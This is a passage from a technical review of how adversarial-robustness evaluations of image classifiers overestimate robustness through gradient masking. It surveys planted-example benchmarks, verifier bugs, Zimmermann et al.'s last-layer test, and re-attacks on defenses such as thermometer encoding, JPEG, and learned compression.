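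They then ran PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, followed by AutoAttack. Of the 260 planted examples, 206 were missed by every attack. Zhou and colleagues measured the planted points' distance from the decision boundary on two networks, with perturbation budgets of 0.2 and 0.5, and the average was less than 0.001 on both. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free random search, so looking for masking by checking whether gradient-free attacks do better would not have revealed a problem here.

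These networks are tiny, with at most 75 input values, and no ordinary training procedure is designed to produce such a result. They prove that a very thorough attack can miss most adversarial examples, but they don't show how often this happens in networks that weren't deliberately built to make attacks fail.

### How exact the verifiers are

The planted examples also exposed errors in the verifiers. On one network with nine hidden adversarial examples, two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, declared all nine inputs robust. Zhou and colleagues traced the fault to a wrong assumption about pooling layers in a library that both programs used, and the library's developers fixed it. A 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, certified 19 of 20 vulnerable inputs as robust on two transformer networks, and the specific cause remains unknown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural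 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes SoundnessBench among the competition's tests. Every instance has an adversarial example, so a verifier that reports robustness probably has a bug.

A verifier without bugs can still be wrong about the network that people run, because most verifiers model exact arithmetic and computers round their results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploited this by adding a hidden component to a robust digit classifier that detected how the computer was doing the arithmetic. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, and another did the reverse. The paper found that state-of-the-art verifiers did not cover all the ways such a network could run. Binarized networks largely avoid the problem because the verifier can treat their computation as exact logic.

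Network size is the more serious limit on exact verification. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* still describes a large gap between the networks that verifiers can fully check and the ones in use, except where engineers deliberately keep networks small, as in aircraft control. Carlini and colleagues propose applying a defense to a small network and verifying that network, reasoning that a defense that fails on a large problem will probably fail on a small one too. This is a sensible way to catch bad defenses, but a good result is less informative, because masking that comes from huge output scores or long chains of computation may not appear in a network with 72 hidden units.

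### Rebuilding the last layer

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found a way to get known answers on full-size defenses. They keep every layer of the defended network except the last, and replace that one so that an adversarial example must exist. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 999 random points from inside the budget and one point from a corner of it, where every pixel changes by the full amount.
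2. Run the original image and all these points through the network, and record what reaches the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, which must put the corner point in one class and everything else in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Move the new decision boundary until it almost touches the corner point, so that random guessing rarely succeeds.
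5. Run the defense's original attack on the rebuilt model.

The corner point is an adversarial example by construction, so a good attack should always find it or another one. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new layer's scores to the original model's range. Otherwise the rebuilt model might not have the saturated outputs that made the attack fail on the original.

They tested 13 published defenses on 512 CIFAR-10 images each and required an attack to succeed on 95% of them. The original attacks failed this test for 11 of the 13 defenses. One defense, which used a teacher network to guide training, had reported a robust accuracy of 60.15%, but its original attack scored only 4% on the test. Because of a programming error, some layers kept updating their statistics during the attack, which changed the model's behavior. With those layers frozen and 75 attack steps instead of 20, the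 attack scored 100% on the test and reduced the real defense's accuracy to 1% or less.

Another defense tried to detect and reject adversarial examples. For detectors, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice, once with a planted example that the detector accepts and once with one that it rejects. In the second version, the attacker's goal is to be rejected. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the first version by luck but should struggle with the second. The attack used to evaluate this defense scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 99%, and it reduced the defense's accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

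### What a failed test proves

A failed test proves that the attack can miss adversarial examples in a network that shares almost all of its layers with the defense, but it doesn't prove that the defense is vulnerable. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a failed test to finding a mistake in a mathematical proof, which leaves the theorem unproven but not necessarily false. If the score is a fair estimate of $q$, the chance that the attack would break a vulnerable model, then an attack that scores 4% provides almost no evidence of robustness when it fails to break the defense.

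The rebuilt model differs from the defended model. Its planted adversarial example is a random corner point, which may be easier or harder to find than the defense's real adversarial examples. Four of the improved attacks broke the real defenses but still failed the test. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a sign that even stronger attacks exist, but the attacks could also have failed because the test is too hard.

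Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since two of the 13 flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack tried to change the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so when the model had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The rebuilt model makes no mistakes on its starting images, so the test couldn't expose this flaw. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to separate good attacks from bad ones. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the hardest setting, easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, and then checking that random guessing does much worse.

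They demonstrated the effect of the test's difficulty on a defense that keeps the classes far apart in the network's hidden layers. As they moved the decision boundary closer to the planted point, the success rates of the original PGD attack and a version with adaptive steps fell, while FAB's stayed at 100%. The test's ranking of the attacks matched their results on the real defense, whose accuracy was 32.32% under the original attack, 8.16% under adaptive PGD and 0.71% under FAB. But FAB had no effect on the model in Croce and Hein's example, so an attack's record on one defense is a poor guide to its strength on another.

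All 13 defenses were breakable, so the study can't show how often the test would wrongly reject a sound evaluation of a robust model. The test has since been useful on a defense outside the original sample. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports a pass rate of only 60% for the original evaluation of that 2024 defense, which a stronger attack then broke.

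## Controlled experiments on masking that nobody intended

Researchers trained the SoundnessBench networks to hide their adversarial examples. Masking also appears in networks designed for other purposes, such as keeping training data private or getting a correct vote count. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change one thing about a model or its training and then repeat the same attacks. None of the models below contains a rounding step or any other part that would obviously break the gradient.

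### A denoiser in front of a classifier

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) took ordinary image classifiers and put a small denoising network in front of each. The denoiser has a skip connection, which carries the image past its layers unchanged, so the layers only compute a correction. They froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser on PGD examples, with a learning rate of around one millionth and for at most one pass through the training images. Adversarial training normally takes dozens of passes.

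The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images for an 18-layer classifier and a budget of 8/255. A random ensemble holds three models and picks one at random each time it runs. The bypass is a form of BPDA that computes the gradient as if the front end weren't there.

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | Finite-difference PGD | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 91% | 0% | 1% | 3% | – |
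| With front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Random ensemble of three | 92% | 2% | 76% | 66% | – |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

The front end raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 88% without making the model any more robust. The bypass attack computes adversarial patterns on the classifier alone, and these still fooled the combined model every time, so the denoising front end must let them through instead of removing them from the image. Boytsov and colleagues found the same effect every time they repeated the recipe on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and with several other classifiers.

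The third row is a useful control. Without any front end, the ensemble had almost no resistance to PGD but kept 76% accuracy under the Square Attack. That attack keeps a random change only if it raises the loss, and it can't compare two losses reliably when they may come from different models. On CIFAR-10, then, the front end blocks gradient attacks and randomness blocks black-box attacks, and a model with both looks robust to everything in a standard test. (On ImageNet, ensembles without front ends did no better against the Square Attack than single classifiers. That would happen if the three members were copies of one pretrained network.)

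Classifiers that had some real robustness gave the most misleading result. Boytsov and colleagues adversarially trained three of them with a budget of 2/255, added front ends, and attacked the ensemble with a budget of 8/255. It scored 90.8% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square Attack. Adversarial examples computed on the classifiers without the front ends, then transferred to the ensemble, reduced its accuracy to 18.2%. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, scored 71.1% at the time. RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models, but a researcher can still run AutoAttack on one and publish the score.

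Boytsov and colleagues tested whether AutoAttack is bad at attacking random ensembles. They built one from three different architectures, again trained at 2/255, with no front ends. Its members averaged 30% accuracy under PGD. The ensemble's accuracy was 64% under PGD without averaging over draws, but 29% under AutoAttack. Randomness alone therefore inflated the accuracy measured with the simpler attack but not with AutoAttack.

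### Five warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed five signs that a model may be masking its gradients, which Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, later used as a checklist:

1. A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. As Gomes points out, such an attack could turn every image plain gray.
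4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.
5. A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The single models with front ends clearly show the second sign. AutoAttack's gradient attacks left the 18-layer classifier with 75% accuracy, but the Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 1%. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, Boytsov and colleagues found that the gradient attack was stronger, as is normal. PGD reduced one network's accuracy to 42%, while its finite-difference version reduced it only to 53%. The front-end models also show the third sign, since their accuracy stayed above zero even when the perturbation budget covered the whole pixel range.

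Randomness can remove the second sign, though. On the ensemble that scored 90.8%, gradient attacks reduced accuracy to 92.4%, and the Square Attack lowered it by less than two more points. An evaluator who ran both kinds of attack would see similar results.

Boytsov and colleagues documented this masking but did not find its cause inside the network. They traced the gradients of one architecture on all three datasets and found no infinite or undefined values. Between 10% and 30% of the entries were small, with or without the front end. The front end also has a skip connection and normalization layers, which engineers use to keep gradients usable. The only difference was that gradients with the front end had more extreme values, by a factor of 10 to 100.

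That difference would fit the earlier one-pixel example, where a ripple too small to matter to the output dominated the slope. The training setup could encourage something similar. The frozen classifier can't become more robust, and the front end's learning rate is so low that it can barely change the image, but the front end can still lower its training loss by making PGD fail. This is only a guess, because the published comparisons add or remove the front end but don't vary its learning rate or how long it is trained.

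### Networks that read ballots

The vote-reading networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot* had no defense, and their zero gradients came from the saturated outputs explained earlier. The networks decided whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. The paper considers an attacker who prints ballots with bubbles that look empty but that the scanner counts as votes.

They ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles and counted how often the gradient was exactly zero at the first step. For a 20-layer network trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, it was zero for all 1,000. For a linear classifier trained on the same images, it was never zero, so the images did not cause the zeros. They also compared two similar-looking marks on a network whose training had included ambiguous marks. One mark had scores of 49.2 and −48.6 and a gradient of zero, while the other had scores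 of 18.5 and −18.1 and a nonzero gradient.

The main experiment kept the network, the images and the attack the same and changed only the loss, from cross-entropy to the difference between the two raw scores, as in the CW loss. The table shows the 20-layer network's accuracy under the step-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack.

| Budget | Ambiguous marks in training, cross-entropy | Ambiguous marks in training, raw scores | Clear marks only, cross-entropy | Clear marks only, raw scores |
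|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 64/255 | 64.5% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 255/255 | 64.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Both networks show the third and fifth warning signs under cross-entropy but not under the new loss. The last two columns show that a network can mask its gradients and still be fairly robust. At 4/255, the attack on the raw scores found nothing either, so the 100% may well be correct. But cross-entropy gives the same 100% even when the attacker can replace the whole image.

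Some of the gradients behind the first column were probably non-zero but wrong. If all of them had been zero, the attack would never have moved, and it should have done equally badly at every budget. At a margin of 37, like that of the second mark above, the true class's term is already too small for 32-bit arithmetic to compute correctly. A larger budget then lets the attack take longer steps in a bad direction.

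It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from 32-bit numbers and how much from the shorter format that graphics processors often use for speed. The researchers reproduced the zero by hand from the last layer's values, which suggests that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic caused it, but they didn't run the networks in 64-bit. The precision matters less to an attacker, who only has to change the loss.

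### Noise added for privacy

Differentially private training limits how much a network can reveal about any one training example. At each update, it shortens every example's gradient to length at most $C$ and adds random noise of size $\sigma C$. These gradients are with respect to the weights, so the method doesn't directly act on the input gradient that an attacker uses. In earlier work, networks trained with some privacy settings seemed more robust to PGD.

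Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, varied $\sigma$ and $C$ on two small digit classifiers. On one of them, with $C = 10$ and $\sigma$ at 2 or 3, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%, although the perturbation budget was large (0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1). They then ran the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image the model gets wrong and moves it toward the original using only the model's labels. It fooled the network trained with $\sigma = 2$ on 98.3% of images, and the same architecture with ordinary training on 19.1%.

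The two attacks used different measures of distance, so their success rates aren't strictly comparable. The Boundary Attack's changes were limited to a total length of 1, while PGD's budget on a 784-pixel image allows a total length of up to 8.4. PGD mostly failed even though it was allowed much larger changes.

The size of the noise, $\sigma C$, seems to matter most. With $C = 10$ and no noise, the Boundary Attack succeeded 17.0% of the time, slightly less than on the ordinary network. Its success rate rose to 26.0% when $\sigma C$ was 3, 51.3% at 6.5, 86.9% at 13 and 98.3% at 20. The formal privacy guarantee depends on $\sigma$ and not on $C$, so a lower $C$ would have avoided most of this increase without weakening the guarantee.

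Boenisch and colleagues found that the private networks had more zero gradients than ordinary ones, and that their remaining gradients were much larger. The other architecture, a version of the older LeNet, also became easier to fool as more noise was added in training, but PGD's success rate never leveled off on it. Private training therefore doesn't cause masking by itself, and the architecture plays some part.

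Saturated outputs are an alternative explanation. Private training can make a network's internal values grow very large, which would produce the same zero gradients as in the ballot networks. Results from the CW attack, which uses raw scores, support this explanation. The attack fooled the network with $\sigma = 2$ and $C = 10$ on every image, with changes about a quarter as large as the ordinary network required. But saturation can't fully explain the results. In three networks whose settings Boenisch and colleagues picked to provoke masking, the CW attack needed larger changes than on the ordinary network, while the Boundary Attack succeeded at least four times as often.

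### Training that constrains the output scores

Several training methods constrain a network's output scores, and researchers have found gradient masking in four of them. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested logit squeezing, which penalizes large scores, and clean logit pairing, which pushes the scores of different unaltered images together. Ma and colleagues tested label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than certain of the true class and to treat the other classes as equally likely. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studied TRADES, a popular kind of adversarial training that rewards a network for giving the same output on an image and on an altered copy.

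The first two numeric columns show accuracy under a standard PGD attack, and the last shows accuracy under the strongest attack in each experiment.

| What changed | PGD, before the change | PGD, after the change | Strongest attack, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing (digits) | 0.0% | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing (digits) | 0.0% | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| Label smoothing with ordinary training (CIFAR-10) | 0.0% | 10.9% | 0.0% |
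| Label smoothing with PGD training (CIFAR-10) | 45.3% | 51.2% | 44.5% |
| Random seed in TRADES (CIFAR-100) | 24.4% | 28.7% | 10.4% |

**Logit pairing.** *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced these methods, along with a version that pairs each image with its own adversarial copy. It reported that this version raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. Mosbach and colleagues recount that another group soon reduced such a model's accuracy to 0.6%. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), that group only had to run PGD for more steps, and it found a bumpy loss surface with small gradients near the starting image.

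Mosbach and colleagues got the corrected figures in the table by using more and larger steps and 10,000 random starting points per image. With a single starting point, the same steps still left 39.0% accuracy with logit squeezing, so most of the remaining drop came from the extra starting points. SPSA, which estimates slopes without computing gradients, left 54.1% accuracy. It climbs the same bumpy surface, so it gets stuck in much the same way.

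The original PGD attack's tuning clearly mattered, since the stronger attack also reduced a PGD-trained network's accuracy from 95.2% to 88.0%. But masking mattered too, because the same weak settings were enough to break the plain network completely. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example, so the gradient was misleading almost everywhere. The squeezed and paired networks also trained on noisy images, and the plain one apparently didn't, so the noise, rather than the squeezing or pairing, may account for some of the change.

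Pairing images with their adversarial copies may give a little real robustness. On the digit task, a network trained this way without ordinary adversarial training kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, about the same as the PGD-trained network. But adding the pairing to full PGD training raised accuracy under the weak attack from 95.2% to 96.6% and lowered it under the strongest from 88.0% to 85.7%, so a researcher using the weak attack would have picked the less robust network.

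**TRADES.** The last row of the table compares two training runs that differ only in their random seed. The worse run looks better under PGD, and researchers usually keep the version of a network that scores highest under PGD during training. Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points lower under the Square Attack than under PGD. Seven of ten runs were unstable with their default settings. All ten were unstable when the weight $\beta$ on the matching term was 1, and none were when it was 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also made instability more common. Gomes measured a similar split between two FGSM-trained networks, one of which kept 26% accuracy under AutoAttack while the other fell to 0% through catastrophic overfitting.

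Li and colleagues came closer to identifying a cause than the other studies because they changed a suspected cause and the effect went away. TRADES computes its training examples by pushing the network's output away from its output on the original image. They replaced this with ordinary PGD, which pushes the output away from the true label. In the unstable runs, accuracy measured with PGD had been an average of 14.7 points higher than with AutoAttack. After the change in training, the gap was 4.2 points, the same as in normal runs, but accuracy on unaltered images was about four points lower than in the unstable runs. In some unstable runs, the network had briefly classified the training attack's images more accurately than the originals. This resembles label leaking, where a network learns to infer the correct label from the perturbation.

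A weak test attack explains part of the gap. PGD took only ten steps, and AutoAttack's step-adjusting version with the same loss lowered the unstable network's accuracy from 28.7% to 19.2%. The Square Attack alone lowered it to 12.2%, so better gradient attacks removed only about half of the overestimate.

To catch instability during training, Li and colleagues used a measure of how much slope an attack leaves unused:

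$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \epsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x L(x^k) \rVert_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\; \nabla_x L(x^k) \rangle$$

Here $x^0$ is the original image and $x^k$ is the image after $k$ steps. The value is zero if every pixel with a non-zero gradient has moved by the full budget in the direction of that gradient, and large if the attack has stopped where it could still increase the loss steeply. The value jumped when runs became unstable, while accuracy under PGD barely changed. When noise was added to the next ten batches of images in response, the same seeds produced normal networks, with an average accuracy of 20.0% under AutoAttack instead of 12.9%. A gradient of zero also gives a value of zero, so the measure would detect no problem in the ballot networks.

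**Label smoothing and imbalanced gradients.** Ma and colleagues attribute the effect of label smoothing to what they call imbalanced gradients in the attack's loss. The gradient of the CW loss has two parts, one that raises the score of the highest-scoring wrong class and one that lowers the true class's score. If the two parts point in opposite directions, the attack follows the larger one, even when the smaller one leads to an adversarial example. Label smoothing makes the wrong classes' scores flatter, which weakens the first part.

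Their margin decomposition attack follows one part of the loss at a time, then switches to the whole loss. On six of the 17 published defenses they tested, it beat the best of four other single attacks by more than two points. The table shows the four clearest cases on CIFAR-10, with ordinary PGD training for comparison. Three of the four defenses use label smoothing.

| Defense | PGD | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
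|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.1% | 45.1% | 36.5% |
| Feature scattering | 69.4% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Bilateral training | 61.2% | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| Sensible training | 60.6% | 39.9% | 34.2% |
| PGD training | 45.3% | 44.7% | 44.5% |

All four appear far more robust than the PGD-trained network under PGD but are less robust than it under AutoAttack. More restarts barely helped PGD. Against adversarial interpolation, 100 restarts of 400 steps each still left 70.7% accuracy, so the misleading region must be much larger than the bumps that logit squeezing creates.

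The new attack also starts with steps of twice the budget, and Ma and colleagues found that large first steps made it clearly stronger. Some of its advantage may therefore come from leaving a flat region rather than from separating the loss. But they also ran ordinary 20-step PGD, keeping the steps the same and changing only the loss. On all four defenses, following the rival's score alone worked better than following the whole loss, which is hard to explain without imbalance. But their measure of imbalance is a poor guide to how much PGD overestimates robustness. It was higher for the MART defense than for sensible training, although MART was about 11 points more robust.

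All four defenses passed all five of the earlier checks. PGD beat FGSM, unlimited attacks always succeeded, and larger budgets made attacks more successful. Transfer attacks and SPSA did worse than PGD, and 100,000 random samples per image found no adversarial examples. SPSA failed because it estimates the slope of the same loss, so the imbalance affects it too. When Ma and colleagues ran it on the separated loss, its success rate on adversarial interpolation rose from 24.8% to 40.3%.

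The results of the checks also depend on how the evaluator runs them. Gomes found that 25 steps of PGD with no limit on perturbation size still left adversarial interpolation with 4% accuracy, which is a warning sign, whereas Ma and colleagues reported complete attack success. Gomes suggests a sixth sign, a large gap between accuracy under a one-step attack and accuracy under stronger attacks. Adversarial interpolation shows this gap, with 76% accuracy under FGSM and 39% under AutoAttack. But its accuracy under PGD was 73.5%, so an evaluator who stopped at PGD would have missed the gap.

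## Re-attacked defenses that use non-differentiable steps

A re-attack tests a published defense again with a better attack and the same perturbation budget. Suppose a model keeps 80% accuracy under its designers' attack and 30% under a later one. The first evaluation overestimated its robustness by at least 50 percentage points, since 30% is itself only an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the strongest possible attack. When a defense has a non-differentiable step, the later attack usually improves on the first mainly by using a better gradient estimate, so most of the drop is due to masking.

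### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, proposed replacing each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones before it enters the network. With ten levels, digit $k$ of the code is

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A pixel value of 0.66 exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6, so its code is 1111110000. Goodfellow and others had argued that adversarial examples exist because networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, which lets many tiny changes add up. The encoding was meant to break this linearity.

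The encoding also blocks the gradient. Each digit is constant except for a jump at its threshold, so its derivative is zero everywhere else and no gradient reaches the pixel. With a budget of 0.031, an attacker can move a pixel from 0.66 to anywhere between 0.629 and 0.691 without changing its code, so the encoding does protect that pixel. A pixel at 0.68 has the same code and the same zero derivative, but an attacker can raise it to 0.71, which switches on the seventh digit.

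Buckman and colleagues therefore designed their own attack, LS-PGA, which works on the discrete codes. A CIFAR-10 network with the encoding kept 50% accuracy under this attack at $\epsilon = 0.031$. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce the same kind of network's accuracy to 1% at about half that budget and 0% at the full budget, so the encoding by itself added no measurable robustness.

The attack's smooth stand-in replaces each jump with a ramp, $\min(\max(x - k/10,\, 0),\, 1)$. At 0.68, the ramp has a slope of 1 for the six digits that are on and zero for the other four. A permitted change can switch only the seventh digit, and the stand-in gives no information about that digit because its slope there is zero. The attack presumably works anyway because the network treats neighboring digits similarly. Using the stand-in in the forward pass as well as the backward pass made the attack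 many times less effective.

Buckman and colleagues also combined the encoding with adversarial training, generating the training examples with seven steps of LS-PGA. They reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10, when the previous best was 50.00%. Athalye and colleagues reproduced about 80% accuracy under LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with BPDA. Ordinary PGD training without the encoding gives about 50% at the same budget, so adding the encoding made the network less robust.

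Athalye and colleagues blame LS-PGA, the attack used in training. It was too weak to find the most damaging examples, so the network never learned to resist them. Testing with LS-PGA couldn't reveal the problem.

The original paper's results showed that its claim of 80% accuracy against white-box attacks was too high. Adversarial examples computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, and white-box attackers can use such transfer attacks too. This attack revealed only 13 points of the 50-point overestimate.

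### Guo's input transformations

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried to remove perturbations from photographs before classifying them. The table lists their five transformations and how Athalye and colleagues attacked each one.

| Transformation | How it works | Non-differentiable | Random | Re-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Averages the predictions for 30 random crops | No | Yes | EOT |
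| Bit-depth reduction | Rounds pixel values to 3 bits | Yes | No | BPDA |
| JPEG | Compresses and decompresses the image | Yes | No | BPDA |
| Total variance minimization | Drops random pixels and rebuilds the image as smoothly as possible | Yes | Yes | BPDA and EOT |
| Quilting | Rebuilds the image from patches of unaltered photographs | Yes | Yes | BPDA and EOT |

Quilting uses a database of a million patches, each 5 by 5 pixels. For each position in the image, it finds the ten most similar patches and picks one at random. (In some of the experiments it always took the closest patch, which made it deterministic.)

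Guo and colleagues recommended gradient masking, as it was later defined. They wrote that a strong defense of this type should be "non-differentiable and randomized", and they expected median filtering to be weak because an attacker can backpropagate through it.

Their strongest defenses kept over 60% accuracy against perturbations with 1% of the image's length. Athalye and colleagues reproduced these results on a different classifier, then reduced the strongest defense's accuracy to 0% with perturbations of the same size. They also made the model output a randomly chosen wrong class for every image.

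This drop is due partly to the attacker knowing more, as well as to a better gradient. The strongest attackers Guo and colleagues had tested knew the network's weights but not that a transformation came first, while Athalye and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge. That is a fair test of the original claim, because Guo and colleagues had argued that such transformations would be hard to attack even for someone who knew about them. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the defense may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the quilting works.

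The difference in what the attacker knew also undermines a comparison in the original paper. Under the DeepFool attack, a combination of three transformations kept 51.51% accuracy, while a network trained on adversarial examples from several models kept 1.84%. But the attacker knew everything about the trained network and didn't know about the transformations, which Guo and colleagues acknowledged favored their defenses.

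### Does removing detail remove the perturbation?

Guo and colleagues also argued, without relying on gradients, that a transformation that discards fine detail should discard adversarial perturbations too, because they are small, fine patterns. Some of their evidence supports this. Four standard attacks fooled an undefended network on nearly every image, but averaging over random crops brought its accuracy back to between 40% and 60%, out of a possible 76%.

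However, those attacks had optimized their perturbations for a network without the transformation. Worst-case robustness depends on whether other perturbations of the same size still cause errors after the transformation is applied.

A short calculation suggests that bit-depth reduction does not shrink an adversarial perturbation on average. Rounding to 3 bits puts the thresholds about 0.125 apart. If an attacker brightens a pixel by 0.031, it crosses a threshold about one time in four, and each crossing raises the rounded value by 0.125. The average increase after rounding is therefore still 0.031, but it is concentrated in fewer pixels. Under a limit on the perturbation's total length, an attacker who knows the thresholds can do even better by changing only the pixels close to a threshold.

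Quilting builds the finished image only from patches of unaltered photographs, which makes it seem safer. But it chooses the patches most similar to the altered image, so an attacker can still influence the result.

The most direct evidence comes from *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. Perturbations computed on an undefended classifier at a budget of 4/255 fooled the same classifier on 19.4% of images when its inputs were JPEG-compressed. JPEG alone caused errors on 10.6%, so it seemed to protect the classifier well. The researchers then computed perturbations that could survive a different purifier, a small diffusion model, without using JPEG's gradient or output. These fooled the JPEG-protected classifier on 82.2% of images.

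The same perturbations succeeded on 94.2% of images behind a simple averaging filter. Many perturbations within the budget therefore survive the removal of fine detail, but an ordinary attack is not designed to find them. The downstream classifier was the same throughout, so the result is evidence about transfer between purifiers but provides little evidence about transfer between classifiers.

### Compression with realistic reconstructions

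Newer defenses of this kind use neural networks to compress and reconstruct the image. *Keep It Real* put JPEG and several of these compressors in front of a 50-layer ImageNet classifier. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 8/255 for JPEG, a learned compressor called Hyperprior, and two settings of another called CRDR.

| Attack | JPEG | Hyperprior | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
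| None | 70.3% | 78.7% | 46.0% | 61.7% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 60.8% | 27.2% | 44.1% | 57.4% |
| BPDA with the identity function | 10.0% | 3.2% | 33.6% | 50.8% |
| BPDA with a trained stand-in | 0.2% | 0.0% | 12.1% | 26.6% |
| PGD through the compressor, 10 steps | 5.2% | 78.7% | 8.6% | 23.9% |
| PGD through the compressor, 400 steps | 0.0% | 79.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

The trained stand-in is a second network that learned to imitate the compressor. For JPEG, "through the compressor" means that a smooth version replaces the rounding step. The last row comes from a smaller sample of images, which is why Hyperprior's accuracy there is slightly higher than with no attack.

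A classifier defended with JPEG compression labels most attacked images correctly if the attacker ignores the compression, but almost none if the attacker has a good estimate of the gradient through it and takes enough steps.

Hyperprior looks almost perfectly robust when attacked through its own gradient. In the random-noise check described earlier, its accuracy after 400 steps was 79.18% with the real gradient and 78.74% when noise replaced it.

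This test alone can't distinguish masking from robustness, because a robust model would also resist both attacks. The other results show that Hyperprior was masking its gradients. It kept 77.84% accuracy under the real gradient even at 16/255, a budget at which the same attack almost completely broke JPEG and both versions of CRDR. But the trained stand-in reduced Hyperprior's accuracy to 0.02% at 8/255, so adversarial examples did exist.

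CRDR is a compressor with an adjustable realism setting, which allowed the researchers to vary realism within one model. A compressor has high realism if its reconstructions, taken together, look statistically like natural images. If a realistic compressor discards the texture of leaves on a tree, it generates new, plausible leaves, whereas a less realistic one leaves visible artifacts.

The high-realism version did better under every attack in the table. The researchers give several reasons to think that this advantage is real:

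- Attacks through CRDR's own gradient beat both kinds of BPDA, the opposite of the pattern for Hyperprior.
- Accuracy fell close to zero at larger budgets, as it should when the gradient is usable.
- The loss surface was no rougher with high realism than with low realism, although both were about six times as rough as for the classifier alone.

These are good reasons to believe that realism adds something besides masking, but they are weaker support for any particular accuracy figure. At 8/255, the high-realism version's accuracy was 24.4% after 10 attack steps, 10.9% after 50, 7.5% after 200 and 6.5% after 400, so most of the robustness measured in a ten-step test came from stopping the attack too early. At 4/255, accuracy settled at about 19% and barely changed between 200 and 400 steps.

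The two versions had different accuracies on unaltered images, but the high-realism version keeps its advantage when only the images each version classified correctly without an attack are counted. After 400 attack steps at 4/255, about 31% of those images were still classified correctly with high realism and 17% with low realism.

Realistic reconstruction didn't help classifiers that were already robust. Putting CRDR in front of 11 leading ImageNet models from RobustBench lowered the accuracy of all 11 at every perturbation budget. At 4/255, these models scored between 58% and 71% without the compressor, compared with 36% for CRDR with the ordinary classifier under a ten-step attack. If realistic reconstruction removed perturbations in general, the robust models should have benefited too. The researchers suggest that compression may destroy the features these models rely on, or that the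 models have adapted too closely to the exact noise PGD produces, but they leave the question open.

Repeating the compression, which earlier work had recommended, mostly adds gradient masking. With 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy was 67.9% when the attacker differentiated through all 50 rounds but 7.1% when they differentiated through only one. Accuracy with a single round of JPEG was 5.5%, so the other 49 rounds added almost no robustness. Repeating CRDR has a similar but milder effect, and the researchers acknowledge that it still masks its gradients to some extent.

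### Quantized networks

Some networks use rounded weights and internal values to save memory and power. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of models that run on small devices, warns that heavy rounding can make the gradient vanish, and that an attacker can get around this by transferring adversarial examples from a full-precision copy. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 8-bit networks resisted some attacks better than their full-precision counterparts. But that study ran existing attacks without adapting them to the rounded networks, so it can't show whether the extra robustness was real.

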